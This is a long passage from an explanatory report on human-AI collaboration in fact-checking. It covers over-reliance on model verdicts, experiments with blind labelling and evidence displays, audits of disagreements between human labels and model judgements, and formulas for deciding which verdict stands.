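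The table's categories are less distinct than they look. The verdict with confidence significantly lowered accuracy when the model was wrong (p = 0.042), but one display listed as having no clear effect lowered it by almost as much. Evidence alone was significantly better than either the verdict with confidence or the opposing arguments, but not significantly better than the other displays. With nine displays to compare, a single p-value of 0.023 is only suggestive. The pattern is more persuasive because it matches Si and colleagues' results for passages and explanations.

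The opposing arguments caused no over-reliance, but accuracy with them was the lowest of all, at 64.9%. This was not significantly lower than the accuracy of people without help. The page had twice as much text as the next longest, and people may have ignored it.

Paying raters for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. In an extra test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. On sentences the model got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters working without its help from about 61% to 67%, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on it.

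People took longer with every display than when working alone, and longest with plain search results, possibly because they had so many to read through.

### Why the evidence stopped helping

To measure the full benefit of evidence, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw it and again took majority verdicts. These were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Replacing the model's verdicts with them raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters.

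The two-point difference shouldn't all be credited to the evidence, because many raters in the later round had probably had practice. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, and the later round was open to everyone who had taken part before.

In a further round, unassisted raters individually got 82.7% of all sentences right, up from 75.1%. When their majority verdicts replaced the model's on the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3%. With evidence, it was practically the same, at 90.5%.

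The most natural explanation is that raters had learned to find evidence without the list. Experienced raters without help were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, about the same as the earlier group with evidence (73.3%). Someone who already knows which search terms to try and which sources to trust gains little from a list of quotations. But the comparison does not track individual raters from one round to the next, so some of the improvement may have come from better raters returning more often.

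For experienced raters, the full display became harmful on average. Those who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, four percentage points fewer than those who saw none of these. Giving way to the model could now reduce their accuracy more, because their own judgement had improved and the model's had not. Organisations that test a tool only on newcomers may therefore miss the harm it could do to experienced fact-checkers' accuracy.

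### Evidence next to the verdict

Most tools show a verdict, and few designers will want to hide it. In a 2026 experiment, Warren and colleagues studied what happens when people can see a verdict and its evidence together. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, with up to five minutes for each. For every claim, they saw a verdict from a 14-billion-parameter model, a certainty score and two boxes they could open to see evidence documents.

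The design varied three things. The model's verdict was right for half the claims and wrong for half, and its certainty was above 50% for half and below for half. The explanation differed between groups. For a claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as its construction takes, one group read why the model considered it false. Another read which passages raised or lowered the model's certainty, and a third got only a sentence restating the verdict and the score. (The score measured how evenly the model was torn between "true" and "false", so it was not the same as confidence in the sense used here.)

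People chose to use the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. High certainty also made them more willing to use it (63% against 47%). Explanations made no significant difference. People who read why the model had reached its verdict accepted 39% of its wrong verdicts, while those who got no real explanation accepted 36%.

Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. By contrast, people clicked on links to sources between 10% and 28% of the time in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite. Explanations seemed to replace some of the reading, since 83% of the people without one opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

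A persuasive explanation did little harm in Warren and colleagues' study but a lot in Si and colleagues' study, even to people who also had the passages. This is probably partly because checking took less effort in Warren and colleagues' study. They gave people two documents and explanations that quoted the relevant parts, while Si and colleagues gave people ten passages averaging 188 words each. Research on other tasks supports this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found that over-reliance fell to zero in the group whose explanations made the AI's mistakes most obvious.

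The experiment made it unusually easy to reject a verdict, because half of the verdicts were wrong and participants could press "Do more research" without having to do any. People might hesitate more if they had to enter a different verdict. Because every group had access to the evidence, the study cannot show how people would have behaved without it.

In pilot interviews, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. Several concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the model, so the researchers changed the buttons and added a time limit to get people to engage with the model. The original version may have been better for an organisation that wants accurate verdicts.

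### Asking for a blind label first

Another way to stop the model's verdict from swaying people is to have them label the claim before they see the verdict, then show it to them and let them change their answer. Almost all the evidence for this method comes from tasks other than fact-checking.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others had to either answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI was wrong, these delays reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, and no one design was clearly better. But accuracy across all the meals hardly differed (57% with a delay, 56% without), and people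 found the delayed versions more complex.

Experts behave somewhat differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each one showed. Eleven saw the model's answers from the start, and eight had to answer before seeing them. When the model flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On findings with the most reliable reference labels, answering first seemed to improve accuracy when the model was wrong (66% against 62%) and to reduce it slightly when the model was right (94% against 96%).

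The radiologists who answered first also hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the model. Committing to an answer seems to make people defend it, which helps only if they are better than the model on those cases. In the DeepMind study, the raters were better than the model on the low-confidence sentences but worse on the set as a whole. That is a reason to ask for a blind label only where the model is unsure.

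*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 participants on how an AI's advice influences decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs meant to make people think before accepting the advice failed to reduce its influence. The failure was clearest among participants who least enjoyed hard thinking.

In fact-checking, Sergeeva and colleagues asked people for a rating before showing them the model's verdict, as Nguyen and colleagues had done in 2018, but neither study had a comparison group that saw the verdict from the start. The results do show that answering first offers limited protection. Before seeing advice, most people were right about three of the five statements on which the AI later misled them. After reading its verdict with a plausible explanation, most were wrong about all three.

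It is also unclear whether answering before seeing the AI's recommendation takes longer. The radiologists took a median of 139 seconds per image when they answered first and 152 when they didn't, but some were several times faster than others, so a real delay could easily go undetected with only 19 participants. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) notes earlier findings that people decide faster when they see the AI's recommendation first.

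Si and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of how much time blind labels would add to fact-checking. People took about a minute and a half longer to judge a claim from passages than from ChatGPT's explanation, which comes to about 25 hours over 1,000 claims. If only the least certain 15% of claims needed a blind label, as in the DeepMind study, the extra time would be less than four hours.

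### Asking for a reason

A quicker option is to let people see the verdict but require them to explain any override, perhaps by pointing to the passage the model misread. If each explanation took half a minute, explaining the 105 overrides in the table of four outcomes would take less than an hour in total.

No experiment described here tested, on any task, the effect of requiring people to give reasons for disagreeing with the model. Warren and colleagues asked everyone who declined a verdict whether the AI was wrong or they needed more information, so there was no comparison group to show what effect the question had. The closest evidence is a 2023 finding by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues that an AI's predictions swayed people's assessments of tweets less when people gave reasons for those assessments. But they gave reasons for their assessments in general, not as a condition for disagreeing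 with the AI.

The difference matters because a requirement that applies only to overrides makes agreeing with the model easier than overriding it. The requirement will probably discourage some overrides, and its effect on accuracy depends on which ones. In the table of four outcomes, 60 overrides were right, 45 were wrong, and 915 of the 1,000 final verdicts were correct. If the requirement discouraged a fifth of both the right and the wrong overrides, correct verdicts would fall to 912. If it discouraged a third of the wrong overrides but only a tenth of the right ones, correct verdicts would rise to 924.

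A rater who overrules the model based on a vague memory of a tour of Alcatraz may reconsider when asked for a source. But a tired rater with good evidence may accept the model's verdict to avoid typing an explanation. Asking raters to explain a random sample of their acceptances too would reduce this temptation, because agreeing with the model would no longer guarantee that they could skip the explanation.

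## Who turns out to be right when human and model disagree

Whether to discourage overrides depends on how often people are right when they overrule the model. Most evaluations of fact-checking models can't measure this, because they use a human label as the reference and count every disagreement as the model's mistake. Even the trained raters who supplied Jain and colleagues' reference labels may have been wrong about some sentences. A few research groups have gone back to the disagreements and checked both the human's and the model's verdicts.

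### Checking the human labels

An early example is SAFE, a Google DeepMind tool from 2024. It splits a long answer into separate facts, searches Google for each one and judges whether the search snippets support it. Wei, Yang and colleagues, who built it, compared its verdicts with crowd workers' labels in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Conventional scoring treats the human labels as correct, so it would count every disagreement as an error by SAFE. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 disagreements themselves, they sided with SAFE in 76 of them.

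The reviewers had built the tool, so they had an interest in its success and probably shared its standard for what counts as support. The result may well be right, but it would be more convincing coming from outsiders who didn't know which label was SAFE's. The study also compared SAFE with crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, dealt with part of this problem by hiding the labels. They had four language models relabel 640 examples from four datasets used to test whether one text is consistent with another. Two members of the team then judged, without seeing either label, every example on which the models' combined verdict differed from the original label. The original label was wrong in 46% of these disputes, of which there were about 180, so the original human labels were right slightly more often than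 the models. The original label was wrong in 62% of the disputes on a dialogue dataset, but in only 28% on a dataset of paraphrases.

The models' confidence helped identify the human errors. When it was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. Some were simple slips, such as marking "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a text that introduces Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

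Reviewing only the disagreements misses cases where the person and the model agree on the wrong label. Nahum and colleagues, for example, kept the original label whenever the models agreed with it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) acknowledges the same gap but guesses that shared errors are very rare. That study covers a different task and attributes most disagreements to mistakes by the models.

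Sometimes neither the human nor the model is clearly right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) started with 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. At least one of four models disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Other language models then screened the reasoning behind the disagreeing verdicts and dropped every case where it looked incomplete or illogical, which left 344. Members of the research team reviewed these and found that the human label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous.

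Among the cases with a clear answer, the model was right 63% of the time, but the screening had already removed the model's weakest arguments. If the human label was right in every case the screening dropped, human labels were wrong in only about 17% of the roughly 700 original disagreements. The model can therefore look much better or much worse than the people, depending on which disputes someone reviews.

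*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and GPT-4o judgments of whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supports a sentence. An independent human judge reassessed 537 randomly sampled pairs of sentence and passage, and agreed more with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) than with the original human judge (0.07). On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores are low, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, but it is a good reason not to treat the original judge's labels as the truth.

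### When a model challenges an expert

Specialists should be harder for a model to correct than crowd workers. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to check deep research reports, which are long documents that AI systems write after searching the literature. Each student had published in the field. The students proposed the research questions, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The final test set covers 15 reports, which implies only five experts.

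About a quarter of the claims, 143 in all, were hidden tests with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in 120 of them. In one, they swapped two citations, so that each paper got credit for the other's finding. In another, they changed the share of soil bacteria carrying an antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300.

Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though their full pay depended on passing this check. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, so the experts must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

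Huang and colleagues then used a procedure that they call Audit-then-Score:

1. The experts' labels form the first version of the benchmark, the set of claims used to test models.
2. A model checks every claim. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and a written rationale.
3. An auditor, in this case the expert, compares that rationale with the one behind the current label. The auditor accepts the change only if the model's evidence or reasoning is stronger.
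4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, with the new rationales attached.
5. Only then do the researchers score the model, using the new version.

The experts knew that both their own labels and the model's contained errors, but they didn't know how good the model was. Each of the three rounds used a stronger system. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

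The table shows who changed whose mind, as a share of all the hidden claims. Its totals match the experts' accuracy before and after the first round.

| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right (corrected by the model) | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right (resisted the model) | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
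| Wrong | Right | Wrong (rejected a good correction) | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (misled by the model) | 2.8% |

Either the experts or the model, but not both, were right on 44% of the hidden claims, and the model was right in 63% of those disputes. If the experts had always deferred to it, they would have scored 73%. They judged each dispute on its merits instead, and scored higher than either they or the model had alone.

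The closest equivalent to an override here is an expert keeping their own label after reading the model's argument. Experts did this on about 19% of the hidden claims and were right in 70% of those cases, which is a rough estimate of override precision. When they deferred to the model, they were right to do so 89% of the time.

The expert and the model were both wrong on another 11.2% of the claims. If the only labels are supported and unsupported, two wrong verdicts always match, which leaves no disagreement to audit. These errors go unnoticed until a better model returns a different verdict.

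The planted errors make it hard to judge how well the procedure would work on ordinary claims. They made up 84% of the hidden claims, whereas only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. A model that flags errors too readily could do well on the hidden claims while persuading experts to reject accurate claims elsewhere. The study had only 23 accurate hidden claims, too few to reveal much about that risk. It also had no comparison group that took a second look without a model, so some of the improvement may come from looking again.

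### Auditing only some of the disputes

Auditing every dispute takes time. Huang and colleagues used the recorded decisions to work out how accurate the labels would have been if the experts had audited only a random share of the disputes in each round.

| Share of disputes audited | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
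| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

Auditing half of the disputes for three rounds gave the same accuracy as auditing all of them for two. Auditing a quarter for three rounds was less accurate than auditing all of them for one. By the end, the last quarter of the audits added only 1.4 points of accuracy. The calculation assumes that experts with fewer disputes to settle would have made the same decisions, but they might have been more careful.

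Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if a second auditor, which was a model, agreed with the expert. The rule raised accuracy from about 86% to 88% after the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% after the third, so the extra check was hardly worth adding.

The project took more than 400 hours of expert work. Most of that time went into the original labels, and about a third went into the three audit rounds. The number of claims that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 at the start to 361, 247 and then 182.

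### When review goes against the model

Other reviews have found mistakes by the model. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims from an answer and checks each against ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

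The annotators had to judge from the search results on the page, not from their own knowledge, so in about a third of its rejections the tool apparently missed support that was available to it. For a person who can override such a tool, this is more useful than an overall accuracy figure, because it suggests that an "unsupported" label is worth rechecking, while a "supported" label is rarely worth overruling.

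Huang and colleagues' results on older datasets were less one-sided than their main result. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims that comes with the evidence for each label, their model disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the reviewers found that the evidence didn't support the label. For the other 17, experts compared the two rationales without knowing which was the model's. They preferred the dataset's in six cases and the model's in four, and couldn't decide in seven.

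The model did far better on two datasets that don't record the evidence for each label. On ExpertQA, experts sided with it in 28 of 30 sampled disputes, although they could use language models, which may have biased the result. On Factcheck-Bench, the researchers reviewed the disagreements themselves and attributed 32 of 36 to faulty labels or unclear claims. SciFact's labels may be better, but reviewers may also find it hard to side with a label that has no recorded evidence.

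### Why they disagree

Often one side has seen less evidence. SciFact contains the claim that bone marrow cells contribute to adult macrophages, a type of immune cell. The dataset labels it false because one abstract found little contribution in one setting. The model drew on wider research, which shows a contribution in other tissues, and the reviewers agreed with the model. Perhaps more often, the model is the side with less evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues had their pipeline search large web collections, all the pages that the annotators had cited reached the model for only six of 99 claims. Most of the collections were missing at least one of those pages, so searching them could not have found them all.

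Both people and models also misread evidence that they have. The model in the Labor Day case had the right sentence and still returned the wrong verdict. A human example comes from the SciFact dataset, which labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract behind the label reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene. But it also reported that a rare mutation was more frequent in patients than in healthy people (0.7% against 0.4%), and other research links that mutation to a higher risk. The model called the claim false, and the reviewers agreed. More searching would not have prevented the labeling error, because the abstract already included the finding about the rare mutation.

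When a claim is ambiguous, the human and the model can both be right. Factcheck-Bench labels the claim "Lawson was first established in 1975" true, while the model classified it as false. The claim is true of the Japanese convenience store company but false of the brand, which goes back to an American dairy store from 1939.

The human and the model may also agree about the evidence but use different label scales. Suppose a sentence makes two points and the sources confirm only one. Factcheck-Bench labels this "partially supported", which Huang and colleagues counted as true when they reduced the labels to two. In their own benchmark, one unsupported part makes the whole sentence unsupported. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o chose "partial support" for 2,421 of 6,742 pairs, while the human judges chose it for 1,652. GPT-4o also chose "no support" about half as often as the judges did.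 Many of those disagreements may be about the boundary between labels.

Professional verdicts are harder still to compare. *VeriTaS* (2026) notes that ratings such as "half true" and "three Pinocchios" often mix several questions, including whether a statement is accurate and whether missing context makes it misleading. One fact-checker could reasonably rate a politician's selective statistic "true" because it is accurate, while another rates it "misleading" because of what it omits. *FACTors* (2025) reduces the verdicts of many organisations to six ratings. It sorts 68 short wordings by hand, covering 72,309 fact-checks, and trains a model to assign most of the others. If that model picks the wrong rating, a later comparison can show fact-checkers disagreeing when they did not.

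The correct verdict can also change over time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese dataset built from 85 questions about misleading information on social media. The answers to 46% of them can change, for example whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, so the dataset gives a reference date for each label. Without that date, a person who checked in March and a model that searched in September could disagree and both be right.

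Research findings can change in the same way. SciFact labels as true a claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. That label fits a 2011 study, but a 2024 study with a longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The later study also counted a broader range of conditions, so the date explains only part of the difference.

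Finally, people and models can apply different values or standards of proof. One claim in Factcheck-Bench is that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s. The benchmark labels it false, while the model called it true because of the medal counts. The reviewers accepted neither label because "remarkable" is a matter of opinion.

A similar problem arose with four claims in Pavlíček and colleagues' test that came from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators considered that origin enough to refute the claims. The model returned "not enough information" because the sources contained nothing about the supposed events. Someone who overrules the model here is applying a different rule about what counts as a refutation, not correcting a misreading, and their organisation has to decide which rule it wants.

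A few disagreements are due to chance. Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same requests for 293 claims twice, and its verdict changed for 20 of them. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Huang and colleagues' experts relabelled the ordinary claims a month after the last audit, with all the models' verdicts in view, and matched their own earlier decisions 92.7% of the time.

### Disagreements with no single right answer

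When two careful people disagree about a claim, at least one of them will disagree with the model, whatever it answers. Amatya and colleagues' two annotators had the same evidence and written rules, and they agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled for support. VeriScore agreed with one of them on 80% and with the other on 75%, so either annotator would have overruled the tool about as often as they would have overruled their colleague.

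Seo and colleagues' reviewers had an even harder time, partly because the screening had left them with the most arguable cases. At first, two reviewers agreed on just over half of them. Further review resolved some disagreements, but 159 cases remained ambiguous. In one, a football report used the nickname "Red Devils", and the statement being checked referred to "United". A reviewer who knows that both names mean Manchester United will find the statement supported, but one who relies on the report alone may not. Neither is wrong unless the instructions say whether outside knowledge counts.

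These cases can also change how models rank. After Seo and colleagues corrected the faulty labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small specialised fact-checking model, fell from second to fifth among the nine models they ranked.

People seem to agree more when someone has already chosen the evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims, each with the passage behind its original label, and both annotators matched the original label on 94% of them. The other studies used different claims, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that many disputes are about which source to rely on rather than what it says.

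None of these studies measured how often professional fact-checkers agree with one another. Professionals might agree more than researchers and paid annotators do because they have more practice, but interviews by Warren and colleagues suggest that their decisions aren't mechanical. Several struggled to explain how they reach a verdict and mentioned gut feeling or instinct, although they pointed to evidence when pressed. Two fact-checkers who disagree on instinct would each need to name their evidence before they could compare their reasoning.

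Ambiguous claims also make override precision less exact than it looks. In the table of four outcomes, 60 of the 105 overrides were right, or 57%. Suppose that 20 of the 105 concerned claims like the one about Lawson, and that the reviewer had counted ten of those as right and ten as wrong. A reviewer who read all 20 claims the way the person did would put override precision at 67%, and one who read them all the way the model did would put it at 48%. With two labels, the overrides would improve accuracy in the first case and reduce it in the second, even though the people and the model made the same decisions in both.

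## Rules for deciding which verdict stands

An organisation usually has to publish a verdict before anyone knows whether the person or the model is right, so it needs a rule for disagreements. It can always use the person's verdict, use whichever verdict was given with more confidence, combine the two with a formula, or ask a third party.

### The human always wins

An override menu puts this rule into practice, because the fact-checker's choice stands. The best argument for the rule is about responsibility and has little to do with accuracy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision.

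At a fact-checking organisation, this responsibility means that editors have to answer the politician who complains, and publish a correction if the complaint is justified. An editor can't do this well for a verdict they believe is wrong, even if the model is right more often than they are. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* argues that, ethical and legal considerations aside, it is unclear why people should take part at all if they could do better by always following a more accurate AI.

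But an editor can be responsible for a verdict without having reached it. Newspaper editors answer for many articles they never checked. Similarly, an editor could decide to publish the model's verdicts on simple statistical claims, and answer for that decision and any resulting errors. Accountability is therefore a good reason to let a person overrule the model on any claim, but a weaker reason to have a person judge every claim.

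The person may also have information that the model lacks, for example because they have just phoned the hospital. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The risk is that people treat ordinary cases as exceptions.

### When overriding helps

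Suppose the model alone has accuracy *m*, people depart from it in a share *d* of cases, and they are right in a share *q* of those. If the only labels are true and false, correct overrides add *dq* to accuracy and incorrect ones subtract *d*(1 − *q*):

accuracy = *m* + *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *m* − *d*(1 − 2*q*)

Overrides therefore help only if *q*, the override precision, exceeds one half. If a model is right 90% of the time and people overrule it in 10% of cases, accuracy rises to 94% when 70% of the overrides are right and falls to 88% when 40% are. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, *q* was 57%, so the overrides helped slightly.

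This condition doesn't include the model's accuracy, but it is harder to meet when the model is more accurate. Someone who overrules at random will be right 10% of the time if the model is 90% accurate, but only 2% of the time if it is 98% accurate.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that a person and a model together are more accurate than the model alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more than half the time. They assume that the model is more accurate than the person and that, when the two agree, their shared verdict stands.

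Their data come from seven medical datasets, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Two of the datasets show the formula at work:

| | Knee MRI scans | Videos of colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (*m*) | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Share of cases where clinicians departed from the AI (*d*) | 29.2% | 15.3% |
| Share of those departures that were right (*q*) | 44.9% | 73.9% |
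| Final accuracy | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The final decisions beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides were wrong more often than right. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

The MRI data don't really fit that explanation, because the clinicians showed little reluctance to disagree. Their first answer conflicted with the AI's in 507 cases, and they kept it in 440 of them. A simpler explanation is that when two parties disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, and the one that is more accurate overall will be right in more than half of the disagreements. People who nearly always keep their own answer when a more accurate model disagrees will therefore usually lose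 accuracy.

### The more confident party wins

One rule is that the more confident side's verdict stands. A person who is 80% sure that a claim is false would be overruled by a model that gives a 90% chance that it's true, but not by one that gives 70%. The rule is attractive because each side decides the cases that are easier for it. The 0.62 confidence threshold in the DeepMind study was a simple version, in which the model's confidence alone determined who decided.

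The rule needs both the human's and the model's confidence to track accuracy. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives this as a condition for its method to work well. The paper used confidence to weight judgements about noisy images and the outcomes of neuroscience experiments.

People are often wrong when they say they are certain. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. A person's record on similar claims is probably a better guide than their stated confidence. It is also harder to manipulate, because anyone who knows that the more confident party wins can claim to be certain.

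Even perfectly calibrated confidence isn't enough to decide which verdict should stand. Suppose a calibrated model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 verdicts, so about ten are wrong. If a person disagrees with ten of them, those may be exactly the ten mistakes. The person should then win every dispute, even though the model is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more generally that any fixed rule using only the parties' calibrated probabilities can do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. To test a rule, an organisation therefore has to check who is right when the two disagree, not just how accurate each is overall.

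### Combining the two judgements

The third rule treats the person's verdict as evidence and uses it to update the model's probability. Suppose the model gives 90% for true, and an independent person who is right 80% of the time says false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, works like this:

1. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the claim is true.
2. The person says "false" about 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, so this answer is four times as likely if the claim is false.
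3. Dividing the odds by four gives 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that the claim is true.

If the model had given 70%, the person's answer would have lowered the odds from 2.33 to 0.58, and the probability to 37%. The same answer therefore reverses the verdict in this case but not in the other.

In general, if the model's probability for true is *p* and a person with accuracy *h* says false, the new probability is

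*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*h*]

This is below 50% whenever *h* is greater than *p*. So in this simple case the formula picks the same verdict as the "more confident party wins" rule, with the person's track record as their confidence. But it also gives a new probability, and an editor may want to treat a claim at 69% differently from one at 90%.

The formula is more useful when a person makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. For example, a cautious fact-checker might correctly label 95% of true claims but only 60% of false ones. This person is 12 times as likely to say "false" when a claim is false as when it is true, so their "false" lowers the model's 90% confidence that the claim is true to 43%. A rule based only on their average accuracy would have kept the verdict at "true".

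*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) develops this method for any number of labels. The method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person chooses each label when a given label is correct. The software multiplies the entries for the person's answer by the model's calibrated probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

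Combining the human's and the model's answers with a formula reduced errors on two sets of images. On the first set, the human error rate was 4.6%, the model's was 6.1%, and the combination's was 2.9%. On the second, the rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. As few as ten images with known answers were enough to set up the method. Calibration mattered a lot, though, because the formula nearly always follows the model if the model is overconfident, and the person if it is underconfident.

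In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) used 4,800 images with different amounts of distortion and asked people whether their confidence was low, medium or high. On the least distorted images, a method that used only the human's and the model's labels was right 89.5% of the time. Adding each one's confidence and typical mistakes raised accuracy to 93.3%. The model's confidence improved accuracy more than the human's, though both helped.

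Steyvers and colleagues found that a model can be a better partner for a person than a second person is, even if the model is less accurate than both people, because people tend to make the same mistakes. This worked only when the human and the model were fairly close in accuracy, since a much weaker partner has little to add.

People in these experiments had to tell bears from dogs, a task where the correct answer is not in dispute. Claims are more difficult, partly because two fact-checkers can disagree about the label and partly because people and models often rely on the same articles.

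### When the formula counts evidence twice

The calculation assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the model's. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that this assumption makes a simple table of the person's errors sufficient for the calculation. The assumption may hold when the person labels a claim without seeing the model's verdict, but it generally doesn't when they have already seen it.

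Suppose the model gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, and a person who has seen this estimate also judges the claim true. The formula multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 90%. But if the person copied the model, they added no information, and the probability is still 70%. If they copy the model half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the probability is 78%.

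Suppose the model rates a claim "true", and some reviewers copy its verdict while others judge the claim themselves. A "false" can only come from a reviewer who judged the claim themselves, so it deserves the full weight of an independent judgment. A "true" deserves less because it may be copied. In practice, people also disagree with the model for worse reasons, such as disliking the newspaper that made the claim.

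Blind labels aren't always independent either. If the model and the fact-checker both rely on the same mistaken news agency report, the formula counts one source as two. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, examine people who make the same error by treating an AI's advice as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. In their mathematical model, even informative advice can make such a person's decisions worse, especially when the overlap is large.

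It is unclear how closely human and model judgments correlate in fact-checking. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between the model's probabilities and those of people working without it was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. But that model had no internet access, while the people could search the web. A model that could search would probably find many of the same pages.

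### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, calling a true claim false has counted as no worse than calling a false claim true. Fact-checkers may well disagree, especially if a platform shows posts labeled "false" to far fewer people.

Let *a* be the cost of calling a true claim false, *b* the cost of calling a false claim true, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Publishing "false" has an expected cost of *pa*, and publishing "true" has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b*. "False" is therefore the better choice when

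*p* < *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If wrongly calling a claim false is as bad as wrongly calling it true, a claim gets the label "false" when its probability of being true is below 50%, so the claim at 37% gets that label. If wrongly calling a claim false is four times as bad, the cut-off drops to 20%, and the same claim no longer gets the label. For a claim that a dangerous medicine is safe, wrongly calling it true may be the worse mistake, which would raise the cut-off above 50%.

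If one kind of error is worse than the other, that also changes when an override is worthwhile. With the same four-to-one ratio, changing "true" to "false" is worthwhile only if the person is right in more than 80% of such cases, while changing "false" to "true" is worthwhile if they are right in more than 20%. An organisation with these priorities might reasonably ask for a second opinion on overrides from "true" to "false" but not on those from "false" to "true".

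Fact-checkers can also leave a claim unrated for now. Suppose that doing so is a tenth as bad as publishing either wrong verdict. Then they should publish "false" only when *p* is below 10% and "true" only when it is above 90%. Neither 69% nor 37% is close to these thresholds, so both claims need more work. Most fact-checkers would presumably conclude this without a formula, but the formula can help them decide which of several hundred claims to work on first.

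### A third party decides

Under the fourth rule, someone else settles disagreements. In the version that Berger and colleagues studied, a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they don't, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

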